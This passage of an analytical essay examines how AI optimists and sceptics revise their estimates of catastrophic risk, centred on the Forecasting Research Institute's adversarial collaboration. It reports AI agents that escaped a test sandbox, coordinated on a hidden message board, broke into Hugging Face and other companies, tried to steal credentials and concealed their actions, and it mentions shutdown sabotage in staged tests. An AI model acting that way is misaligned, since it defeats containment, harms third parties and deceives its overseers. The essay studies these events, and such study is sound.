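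The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is now very worried about AI, but he was never an optimist about it. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls agreeing with critics who called AI a con, and thinking that young researchers who studied rogue AI were wasting their talent. Then AI kept learning to do things the critics had ruled out, so he compared forecasters' records. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. But Daniel Kokotajlo had predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Bregman decided to take Kokotajlo's later scenario seriously. In that scenario, *AI 2027*, AI kills most of humanity in 2030.

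Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to trust him on how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the successful forecasts Bregman describes are about what AI can do and how many people use it. Bregman also compares one of the least accurate sceptics with one of the most accurate alarmists, and leaves out people who expected capable AI but no catastrophe.

His case shows why impressive AI can frighten a sceptic but not an optimist. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, and raises their estimate of the chance that it will arrive from 1% to 60%. Their estimate of the overall risk rises from 0.2% to 12%, although they think superintelligence is as dangerous as before. A technology optimist who already expected superintelligence, and thought it would be safe, doesn't need to make this revision when an AI proves a theorem.

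### People who held firm or became less worried

Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, co-founded several Silicon Valley companies and teaches at Stanford. He has suggested that AGI may already exist. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a September 2026 conversation with Mounk, he put extinction from AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. A few weeks later he told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of machines rising up was "complete and absolute nonsense".

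Kaplan's main argument, in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026), is that AI is more likely to help with the real threats to humanity, such as pandemics, asteroids and failing power grids, than to make them worse. He says that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, for example, but others could use it to develop vaccines. This works only if the vaccine arrives in time. His list of threats also excludes a hostile or uncontrolled AI, which is the threat in dispute. Kaplan does want independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, which is a much stricter policy than his estimate of extinction risk might suggest.

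The technology journalist Carl Franzen is a lifelong enthusiast. Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could call on friendly AIs if it didn't. He worries much more about people using AI against each other. He has revised his views on other technology, admitting that smartphones and social media may have done far less good than he first believed.

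Smith holds almost the same belief as Franzen about very advanced AI, yet he is much more worried than he used to be. They differ because Franzen expects power and wisdom to arrive together, whereas Smith's starvation scenario requires only an AI that controls a lot of software. A reader who replied to Kaplan's essay at Persuasion imagined a calculator wired to a gun that fires whenever the answer is 13. It would shoot anyone who enters 6+7, however stupid it is in every other way. Both men's views depend on whether an AI can be powerful enough to kill people long before it is wise enough to spare them. Franzen would have reason to worry more if narrowly capable systems began to cause large accidents.

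The psychologist Steven Pinker also remains unpersuaded. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes him as saying that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow into omniscience, and that every intelligent system depends on knowledge from observation and experiment. Ball makes a similar argument about the limits of intelligence. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, so some later model will surpass humans. He also accuses Pinker of considering further progress implausible at every stage since 2019. If that is fair, Pinker should expect more capable AI than he used to, but he could still think its need for experiments would keep it from taking over.

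Andreessen's recent remarks are about work. In April 2026 he called stories of AI job losses "all fake", and in May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI workers never get sick or file complaints with human resources, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. Neither remark shows whether he still puts the risk of extinction near zero. His firm's conduct gives no sign that his view has changed. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile, cites a *New York Times* count in which the firm and its two founders had given over $115 million in the current American election cycle, more than any other disclosed donor. It also cites a former official who told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist can in practice veto proposals to regulate AI. The White House denies this.

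Some people became less worried. One forum author reported that their P(doom) had fallen from about 5% to about 1%. The drop apparently happened in the second half of 2025, since the post mentions the defeat of a proposed moratorium on AI regulation by American states. The author reasoned that revenue was spreading across many companies, that governments remained far stronger than any company, that the public was coming to dislike AI, and that expected dates for AGI were moving further off. However, the author presented both figures as a matter of mood.

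A fall from 5% to 1% is larger than it looks, because it requires evidence about five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The author listed several reasons to expect more risk, and a reader replied that it wasn't clear how the list justified such a drop. One reason for the drop has also become less convincing, because by November 2026 Bregman was citing an estimate that AI was running five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

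*why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* describes a change of mind prompted by philosophical work rather than news about AI. The writer had considered superintelligence the greatest existential risk for years after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about it. The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity then persuaded the writer that the usual case for AI risk rests on a mistaken philosophy. Someone who gave up the belief for that reason would probably not return to it because of an incident in a laboratory.

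### Opposite readings of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. An independent investigation published in August by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that the agents used message boards to plan a cover-up. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly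 Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

Kaplan sees little here to explain. In what appear to be his replies to readers at Persuasion, he writes that OpenAI removed the model's instructions not to hack, put it in a sandbox with holes and told it to hack, so it hacked. He blames the sandbox, compares the test to research that makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and objects to people who attribute malevolent intentions to the software.

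By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the independent investigation, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation. She fears that later swarms will hide their activity better, so there may never be another warning as clear. Borretti cites METR's investigation as an example of the trend that changed his mind about alignment.

Kaplan's argument implies that the agents would have hacked something whether or not the world is heading for catastrophe, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. That is a fair account of why they hacked at all, but it explains much less about whom they attacked, why hundreds of them coordinated on a hidden board, or why they tried to conceal it, since nobody had asked for any of that. Another reader at Persuasion replied that the system did what its training rewarded, which was not what its users wanted.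 On that reading, the incident is the same kind of failure as the boat that set itself on fire for points, on a larger scale.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two long-standing supporters of technological progress who see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They still accept that the agents violated instructions, broke into outside databases and hid their cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Someone with this view can reject all talk of machine desires and still raise their estimate of the risk.

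If Kaplan is right that the cause was a careless test, then a leading AI company built a faulty sandbox for agents it had told to hack, and an outsider had to tell it they had escaped. This counts against the optimist's belief that people will notice faults in time, even if it doesn't affect the belief that AI is a tool. But Hugging Face did detect the intrusion, and the damage was not permanent, so the incident is also an example of people catching a fault and surviving it.

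Later incidents could help decide between the two readings. The Nation reports that Anthropic's agents hacked four companies, that a Meta agent hacked another, and that OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems, a code repository used across the industry. Researchers say OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI calls their actions benign. Kaplan's explanation would fail in any case where the agents had their normal restrictions and nobody had told them to hack. If every case turns out to be a badly built hacking test, Cotra and Borretti should give the incidents less weight as evidence of how AI behaves in ordinary use.

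### Who writes a conversion story

Smith explained his change of mind because readers asked what had caused it, and Borretti explained his because his followers had noticed he sounded different. An optimist who quietly kept the same opinion had no such reason to write. People who publicly defend an unchanged view are also unusual. Franzen was answering a wave of alarm in September 2026 that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation, and Lehmann invited Kaplan to respond to what she called hysteria in the media.

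This can badly mislead readers. Suppose that out of 1,000 optimists, 100 become more worried, 100 become less worried and 800 don't change their views. If 20% of the first group, 5% of the second and 1% of the third publish an essay about it, readers will find 20 essays by people who became more worried, 5 by people who became less worried and 8 by people who didn't change their views. They might conclude that most optimists are changing their minds and that most of those are becoming more worried, when 80% haven't changed their views and the rest have split evenly.

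People also write these accounts in hindsight. Readers can check Smith's earlier view in what he published in 2023, but Borretti says he had only "implicitly believed" that people would want to stay in control of AI, which means he put the belief into words after he had begun to doubt it. The reasons people give may also not be the ones that changed their minds. Smith's remark about his rabbit is valuable because few writers mention their mood, although it presumably affects many of them.

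Nobody knows how many people changed their minds and told no one. Investors who became frightened of AI might keep quiet to protect the value of a fund, as might activists who became less frightened but didn't want to upset colleagues. We know about the forum author's fall from 5% to 1% only because that person spent about half an hour writing a post.

Surveys include people who would never write an essay. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll from 9 September 2026, with about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The journalist Joe Weisenthal described the results as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. But the 64% covers the general public rather than technology optimists, and it doesn't show which individuals changed their minds. The firm is aligned with the Democrats, and a Washington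 think tank has accused it of asking leading questions in its AI polls. To find out how often optimists revise their estimates, researchers would have to choose a group in advance, ask each person the same question before and after new evidence, and count everyone whose answer stayed the same.

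## What happened when sceptics and worried experts argued for eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a study that avoids the bias of conversion essays. It asked 22 people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, both before and after eight weeks of argument. Half of them began by thinking this very unlikely, and half thought AI a serious danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), in December 2025.

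### The tournament of 2022

The study came after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI's researchers ran from June to October 2022. Specialists in AI and other dangerous technologies worked alongside superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, which made their disagreement about extinction harder to explain.

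Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given the arguments a fair chance. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before. He thought a couple of months wasn't enough to absorb it while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

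FRI responded with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why and what would settle the disagreement.

### Who took part and how far they moved

FRI drew its 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good written reasons. For the 11-member concerned group, FRI looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then searched more widely.

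The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

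Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

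Lohn used the same two starting medians to show how a probability can obscure how little someone knows. In odds form, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The sceptics contributed little to this convergence. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, one didn't move, and one corrected a typing error, which made them appear a thousand times more worried. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

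Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave reasons that had little to do with the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these three had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Another of the six went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that early humans had driven fewer related species to extinction than the participant had thought, and one gave no reason.

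The remaining participant lowered their P(doom) from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI might take over without killing everyone. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe excludes outcomes where people survive under an AI's rule, so the estimate fell even though there was no sign that the participant thought people were more likely to stay in control.

FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news for eight weeks without arguing, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news in spring 2023. The explanations suggest, though, that the arguments had less effect than the medians imply.

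### Measuring what would change a mind

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The participants and FRI's staff proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. FRI asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four. Each participant gave the probability that the event would happen, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen can then be calculated.

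A question's value of information is how far a person expects its answer to move their belief. It depends on how much each possible answer would change their mind and on how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two people who each give their crux a 20% chance of happening:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
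| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The concerned participant has a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7. The average size of the movement is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points. For the sceptic, it is 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points.

In both cases the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, average to the present one. They have to, because anyone who expects to become more worried on balance should already be more worried. One sceptic, who had put the risk at one in 100 million, noticed during the study that they saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They immediately raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a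 10% chance that they will one day put it at 1%.

FRI didn't measure value of information in percentage points, because it thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. It used logarithms, which give more weight to proportional changes near zero:

value of information = P(event) × D(estimate if it happens) + P(no event) × D(estimate if it doesn't)

D(new) = new × log(new/old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new)/(1 − old))

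D is how much people would expect their forecasting score to improve if they used the new estimate instead of the old one, where the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. FRI then divided the result by the value of asking an infallible oracle whether AI will cause the catastrophe, which is the highest value any question could have. On this measure, the concerned participant's crux is worth about 5% of the oracle's answer and the sceptic's about 9.5%. So the sceptic moves an eighth as far in percentage points but learns almost twice as much relative to what there was to learn.

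FRI chose those figures to match its results. Among participants' single best questions, the median value was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the sceptics.

Other questions made no difference to forecasts of P(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the published data and code, includes a sceptic given the pseudonym Eve. She saw a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and that some security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Her P(doom) was 3% whether or not that happened. For the median person in both groups, P(doom) also did not depend on whether American economic growth reached 4% a year or whether the US government required companies to test AI systems before release.

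### Whether the two sides understood each other

FRI tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that people hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, the concerned participants wrote that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The sceptics gave much the same list, but added that AIs may have no wish to harm people and that 2100 is too soon.

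The sceptics described the other side's views about as well. They mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They were much more likely than the concerned group to mention the argument that an extremely dangerous possibility deserves caution even if it is unlikely.

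Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because a person can list an argument without understanding why others find it persuasive, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, who had spent more than twice as many hours on the project as they had. But Alexander's explanation now looks weak, at least in its simple form, because these sceptics spent 80 hours on this subject with people whom AI safety funders had recommended, and their median moved by 0.02 percentage points.

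### What the next few years could settle

A second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen soon. The concerned group did give a 40% chance to some events that the sceptics put at 1%. But if this explained the disagreement, the two groups should have given similar risk estimates when they imagined the same event happening. The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions.

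| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 30% | 30% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
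| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |

Even when both groups imagine the same event, their estimates differ by at least a factor of 20 in every row. FRI found that no single question resolving by 2030 would remove more than about 5–10% of the disagreement. It didn't ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together, so short-term events could matter more than that figure suggests.

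The first question in the table was the best one for bringing the groups together. FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and in 49 of the 121 pairs, some version of this question would do the most to narrow the gap. In the middle pair, the sceptic Blake put the risk at 0.20% and the concerned participant Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake's estimate would barely change whatever the evaluators found, while Yael's would rise to 30.5% if they found the abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't.

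A finding of dangerous abilities would therefore push this pair further apart, to about 30 points. They can expect to converge only because both think the evaluators will probably find nothing, which would reassure Yael. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes using the pair's pooled 22% probability of a dangerous finding. They give an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% less than before, but their own inputs average closer to 21.7. The 5.35% apparently comes from the logarithmic measure, which doesn't convert directly into points. On either figure, the most effective question FRI found, with seven years to run, would probably close the gap by about one point.

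Andreessen's complaint that arguments for existential risk yield no testable predictions is wrong about these participants, who made dozens. But he could point out how little a failed prediction would change their estimates. If the evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall only from 25% to 22.78%.

The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than any theory. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if the evaluators found all three abilities, although an appendix to the same study gives the figure as 0.25%. Two sceptics would raise their estimates to 5%, Kim from 0.02% and Gus from 0.5%. Kim said an AI that spread like a virus would be "an incredibly scary thing".

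The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what such a finding would mean. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points, but Ume's would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a powerful AI with hostile aims would hide its abilities from testers, so an AI that displayed them openly would probably be on our side.

### The evaluator question since 2025

The exact wording of the best crux makes it possible to compare it with what has happened since. It asks whether, by 31 December 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a project with similar aims will conclude that leading AI models can do three things:

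1. **Replicate.** They can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
2. **Acquire resources.** They can independently get the computing power, money or other things they need to run and to copy themselves.
3. **Evade deactivation.** They can resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The models must show these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The evaluators decide what counts as effective, and if they disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe.

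Models have come closer to some of these abilities. The agents' attempts to hide the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the disputed attempts to steal credentials at RubyGems and the shutdown sabotage in staged tests all bear on acquiring resources or evading shutdown. But none of these accounts includes a model copying itself to new machines, and it is easier for a model to hide from an owner who isn't looking than to keep running when the owner is trying to switch it off. METR's findings on the break-in also don't establish that models have all three abilities, so the question remains open.

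The third condition is also vague enough to cause disputes later. A few copies of an AI restarting one another on rented servers might satisfy it, or it might require an AI to take over a guarded data centre. Blake expected evaluators to push a model into suspicious behaviour under artificial conditions, and Eve thought safety organisations had a strong incentive to announce that the abilities had appeared. Kaplan made a similar objection to the Hugging Face evidence three years later. Someone who expects AI to be safe will imagine the mildest event that fits the wording, while someone who expects danger will imagine something much worse, so their answers could differ even though they would react the same way to the same event.

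Recent events also bear on two other questions in the table. Hacking is on FRI's list of power-seeking behaviours, so the July break-in might count towards the question about developers disabling an AI. A judge would have to decide whether the agents acted autonomously, which Kaplan would deny, and whether stopping some agents amounts to disabling the system. If the answer to both is yes, an event that the sceptics had given a 5% chance of happening by 2030 happened in 2026, and by their own forecasts their median should rise to 0.20%.

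The mathematics question covers the Riemann Hypothesis, so the proof that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026 could settle the question if mathematicians confirm it and credit AI with the key steps. Surprisingly, the sceptics thought this outcome more likely than the concerned group did. It would raise the sceptics' median risk estimate only to 0.12%, and the concerned group would become slightly less worried. The announcement prompted Wang to warn the world about superintelligence, but these forecasters had considered such an event in advance and judged it almost irrelevant to the risk.

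### Trusting your own side

For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if the median superforecaster came to put it at 5% or more, and at 0.02% if not. The median concerned participant would put it at 6% if three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, and at about 32% if not.

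The two groups did not trust each other equally. News that superforecasters had become worried was worth 0.43% of the maximum to the concerned group, while news that alignment researchers had become less worried was worth nothing to the median sceptic. Gus explained that if those researchers couldn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them when they changed their minds. Learning whether the researchers had become less worried would drive the groups further apart. In the pair that FRI used to illustrate this, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

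This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' views as evidence. If people whose reasoning you trust have become alarmed by 2030, something alarming has probably happened. One sceptic did conform during the study, doubling a forecast because most of the others were higher.

The sceptics' result is somewhat uncertain. FRI discarded four sets of answers to the superforecaster question as inconsistent or implausible, more than for any other question. When it simulated different samples of 11 sceptics, the question ranked above each of the others in only about 75% of them. The concerned group's preference for alignment researchers was more robust.

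### A thousand years instead of seventy-seven

The third explanation was that the groups expected different long-term futures, although, surprisingly, both expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

FRI asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected many important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought robots would lag behind software. They also saw a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

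At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and typical well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
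| Never in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The figures are medians of separate answers, so the columns may not add up to 100%. The last row implies that sceptics see a 30% chance of at least one of these outcomes and the concerned group a 40% chance. The sceptics think the risk is spread over centuries, while the concerned group put nearly all of it before 2100.

The two groups' figures of 30% and 40% are close because they use a wider definition of disaster and a longer period. For the years before 2100, the wider definition cuts the ratio between the groups from more than 150 to under 5, but the gap is still 27 percentage points, larger than the gap over existential catastrophe. The totals come close only over the longer period. Citing the thousand-year figures as agreement leaves out the sceptics' view that humanity probably has a century or more to prepare.

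Even complete agreement about a long-term forecast might not help resolve the dispute over risk. FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and even the most sceptical member of the concerned group gave a higher figure than any sceptic. This question was the most informative of all for the concerned group. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it was irrelevant.

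Two concerned participants disagreed about whether the growth would mean higher or lower risk. Vincent put the risk at 60% if the growth occurred and about 14% if it didn't, because an AI able to transform the economy could probably also destroy the world. Stella put it at 1% if the growth occurred and about 20% if it didn't. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so in her view the growth would prove that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

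### Four things must go wrong, or four things must go right

The last explanation was a difference in worldview that has little to do with AI. Teshi, one of the concerned participants, said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, give each a probability and multiply. Worried people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four items and each item has a 50% chance, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second a 94% chance. Two people could agree on the probability of every step and still reach very different estimates, because they assumed different things about what happens by default.

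The groups justified their starting points with different parts of history. The sceptics emphasised that the world usually changes slowly, that people respond to threats, and that confident predictions of technological disaster, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, have often failed. The concerned group pointed to the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that people could go on living safely alongside AI much cleverer than themselves.

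This explanation fits what the participants wrote, but FRI tested it less directly than the other three. It did not measure worldview, and partly inferred the difference in worldview from how much disagreement the other explanations didn't account for. The podcast analysis by Truong and colleagues traced disputes about existential risk mainly to causal claims and forecasts. The two findings are compatible, since a person's default assumption would affect nearly every causal claim they made about AI, though they suggest different remedies. An experiment can settle a causal claim, but one experiment is unlikely to change how someone weighs theory against precedent.

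### How far to trust the forecasts

The study depends on participants' predictions of how they would change their minds, and there are signs that they predict this badly. Concerned participants mostly said that new government policies would have little effect on their estimates. Yet during the eight weeks, three of them cut their estimates because policymakers had begun to pay attention, one by half.

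Their answers also changed with the time they spent. When FRI asked what the risk would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, the concerned group's median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour. Disasters that had seemed a reason for alarm now seemed reassuring. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

Both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's near-term progress, according to a September 2025 follow-up described in the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to benchmark results that later occurred. They expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

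The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration all came from that tournament, so the Olympiad miss counts against their judgement of timing. It should weaken their argument that 2100 is too soon, and make 2450 look very late for AI to overtake human influence. It has less bearing on their other arguments. They already expected powerful AI this century, and an early gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether an AI would want to kill people or could reach the most remote of them. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100. The experts' Olympiad forecast was closer, but it was still off by five years.

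The simplest way to learn more would be to ask the same 22 people the original question again. In 2023, several of them said what kind of event would alarm them, and their current estimates would show whether events like those of 2026 have had the effect they predicted.

### Sceptics who were not technology optimists

With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants can change a median, and FRI found that it couldn't reliably rank many of its questions. Open Philanthropy funded the study and recruited participants, which also affects how far the results apply, and some of the questions rely on its researchers as judges. There's no sign that it influenced the forecasts. But the concerned group represents people whom one funder of AI safety work considered good advocates, and other worried people might have argued differently or revised their forecasts more.

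The sceptics are a poor stand-in for technology optimists such as Andreessen or Ball. FRI chose them because they gave a low estimate of one risk and reasoned well, not because they believed that technology does good when governments leave it alone. Most were practised forecasters who start from how often similar things have happened, and they had agreed to spend weeks having their views challenged. An investor with money in AI companies and a public reputation to defend might change their view less than the sceptics did, or more. We don't know which, because nobody has asked investors to spend 80 hours on the question.

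Many of these sceptics described themselves as worried. Gus considered a 1% risk high. Another sceptic saw "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity. An optimist who shares their low estimates but opposes regulation disagrees with them about what governments should do. FRI chose its questions to find what would change people's probability estimates rather than their views on policy.

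## Experiments with readings, talks and briefings

Most people learn about AI risk from an article, a talk or a conversation. Few will spend 80 hours on it, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration did. Several researchers have measured opinions before and after these shorter encounters. Those who compared newcomers with people who already knew the arguments found that the newcomers' opinions changed more.

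### Interviews before ChatGPT

In early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. Some who objected expected testing to reveal any problem before release, just as optimists expect people to find faults in time.

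Of the 30 people who said during the conversation that nobody would ever build AGI, nine also gave a date for it. The analysts checked four of these cases, and in all four the person gave the date after saying AGI would never be built. At least some of the nine had apparently changed their minds, though about what AI will be able to do rather than how dangerous it is.

Five or six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. But Gates asked them only to say yes or no to whether their beliefs had changed, so the answers don't show how far or in which direction. People who had enjoyed a long conversation may also not have wanted to call it useless. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have limited how many volunteers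 were already worried, but Gates has said that the response rate was very low and biased the sample towards friendly people.

### Four readings for AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used short texts instead of conversations. He had a language model pick out the main objections in 42 of Gates's transcripts and turned them into nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". He then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The 111 who answered, about 10%, rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Each person then received one of four passages at random and rated the statements again.

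- Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fears about alignment.
- Bill Joy warned in a well-known essay about the dangers of technology, mostly technologies other than AI.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid scenario set in the near future.
- A *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, and served as the baseline.

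People became slightly more worried on average, but Field found no clear effect of any passage. Readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Some readers argued with what they read. One, annoyed by a passage that extended a trend on a graph, wrote that the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually produce transistors smaller than the shortest length in physics.

Field suspects that people are defensive and that their worldviews are hard to shift. The small sample explains the result at least as well. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If their answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, a survey of this size could reliably detect a passage's effect only if it moved average agreement by about 0.6 points more than the baseline did, which is a lot to expect from five minutes' reading.

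### Whether ignorance explains scepticism

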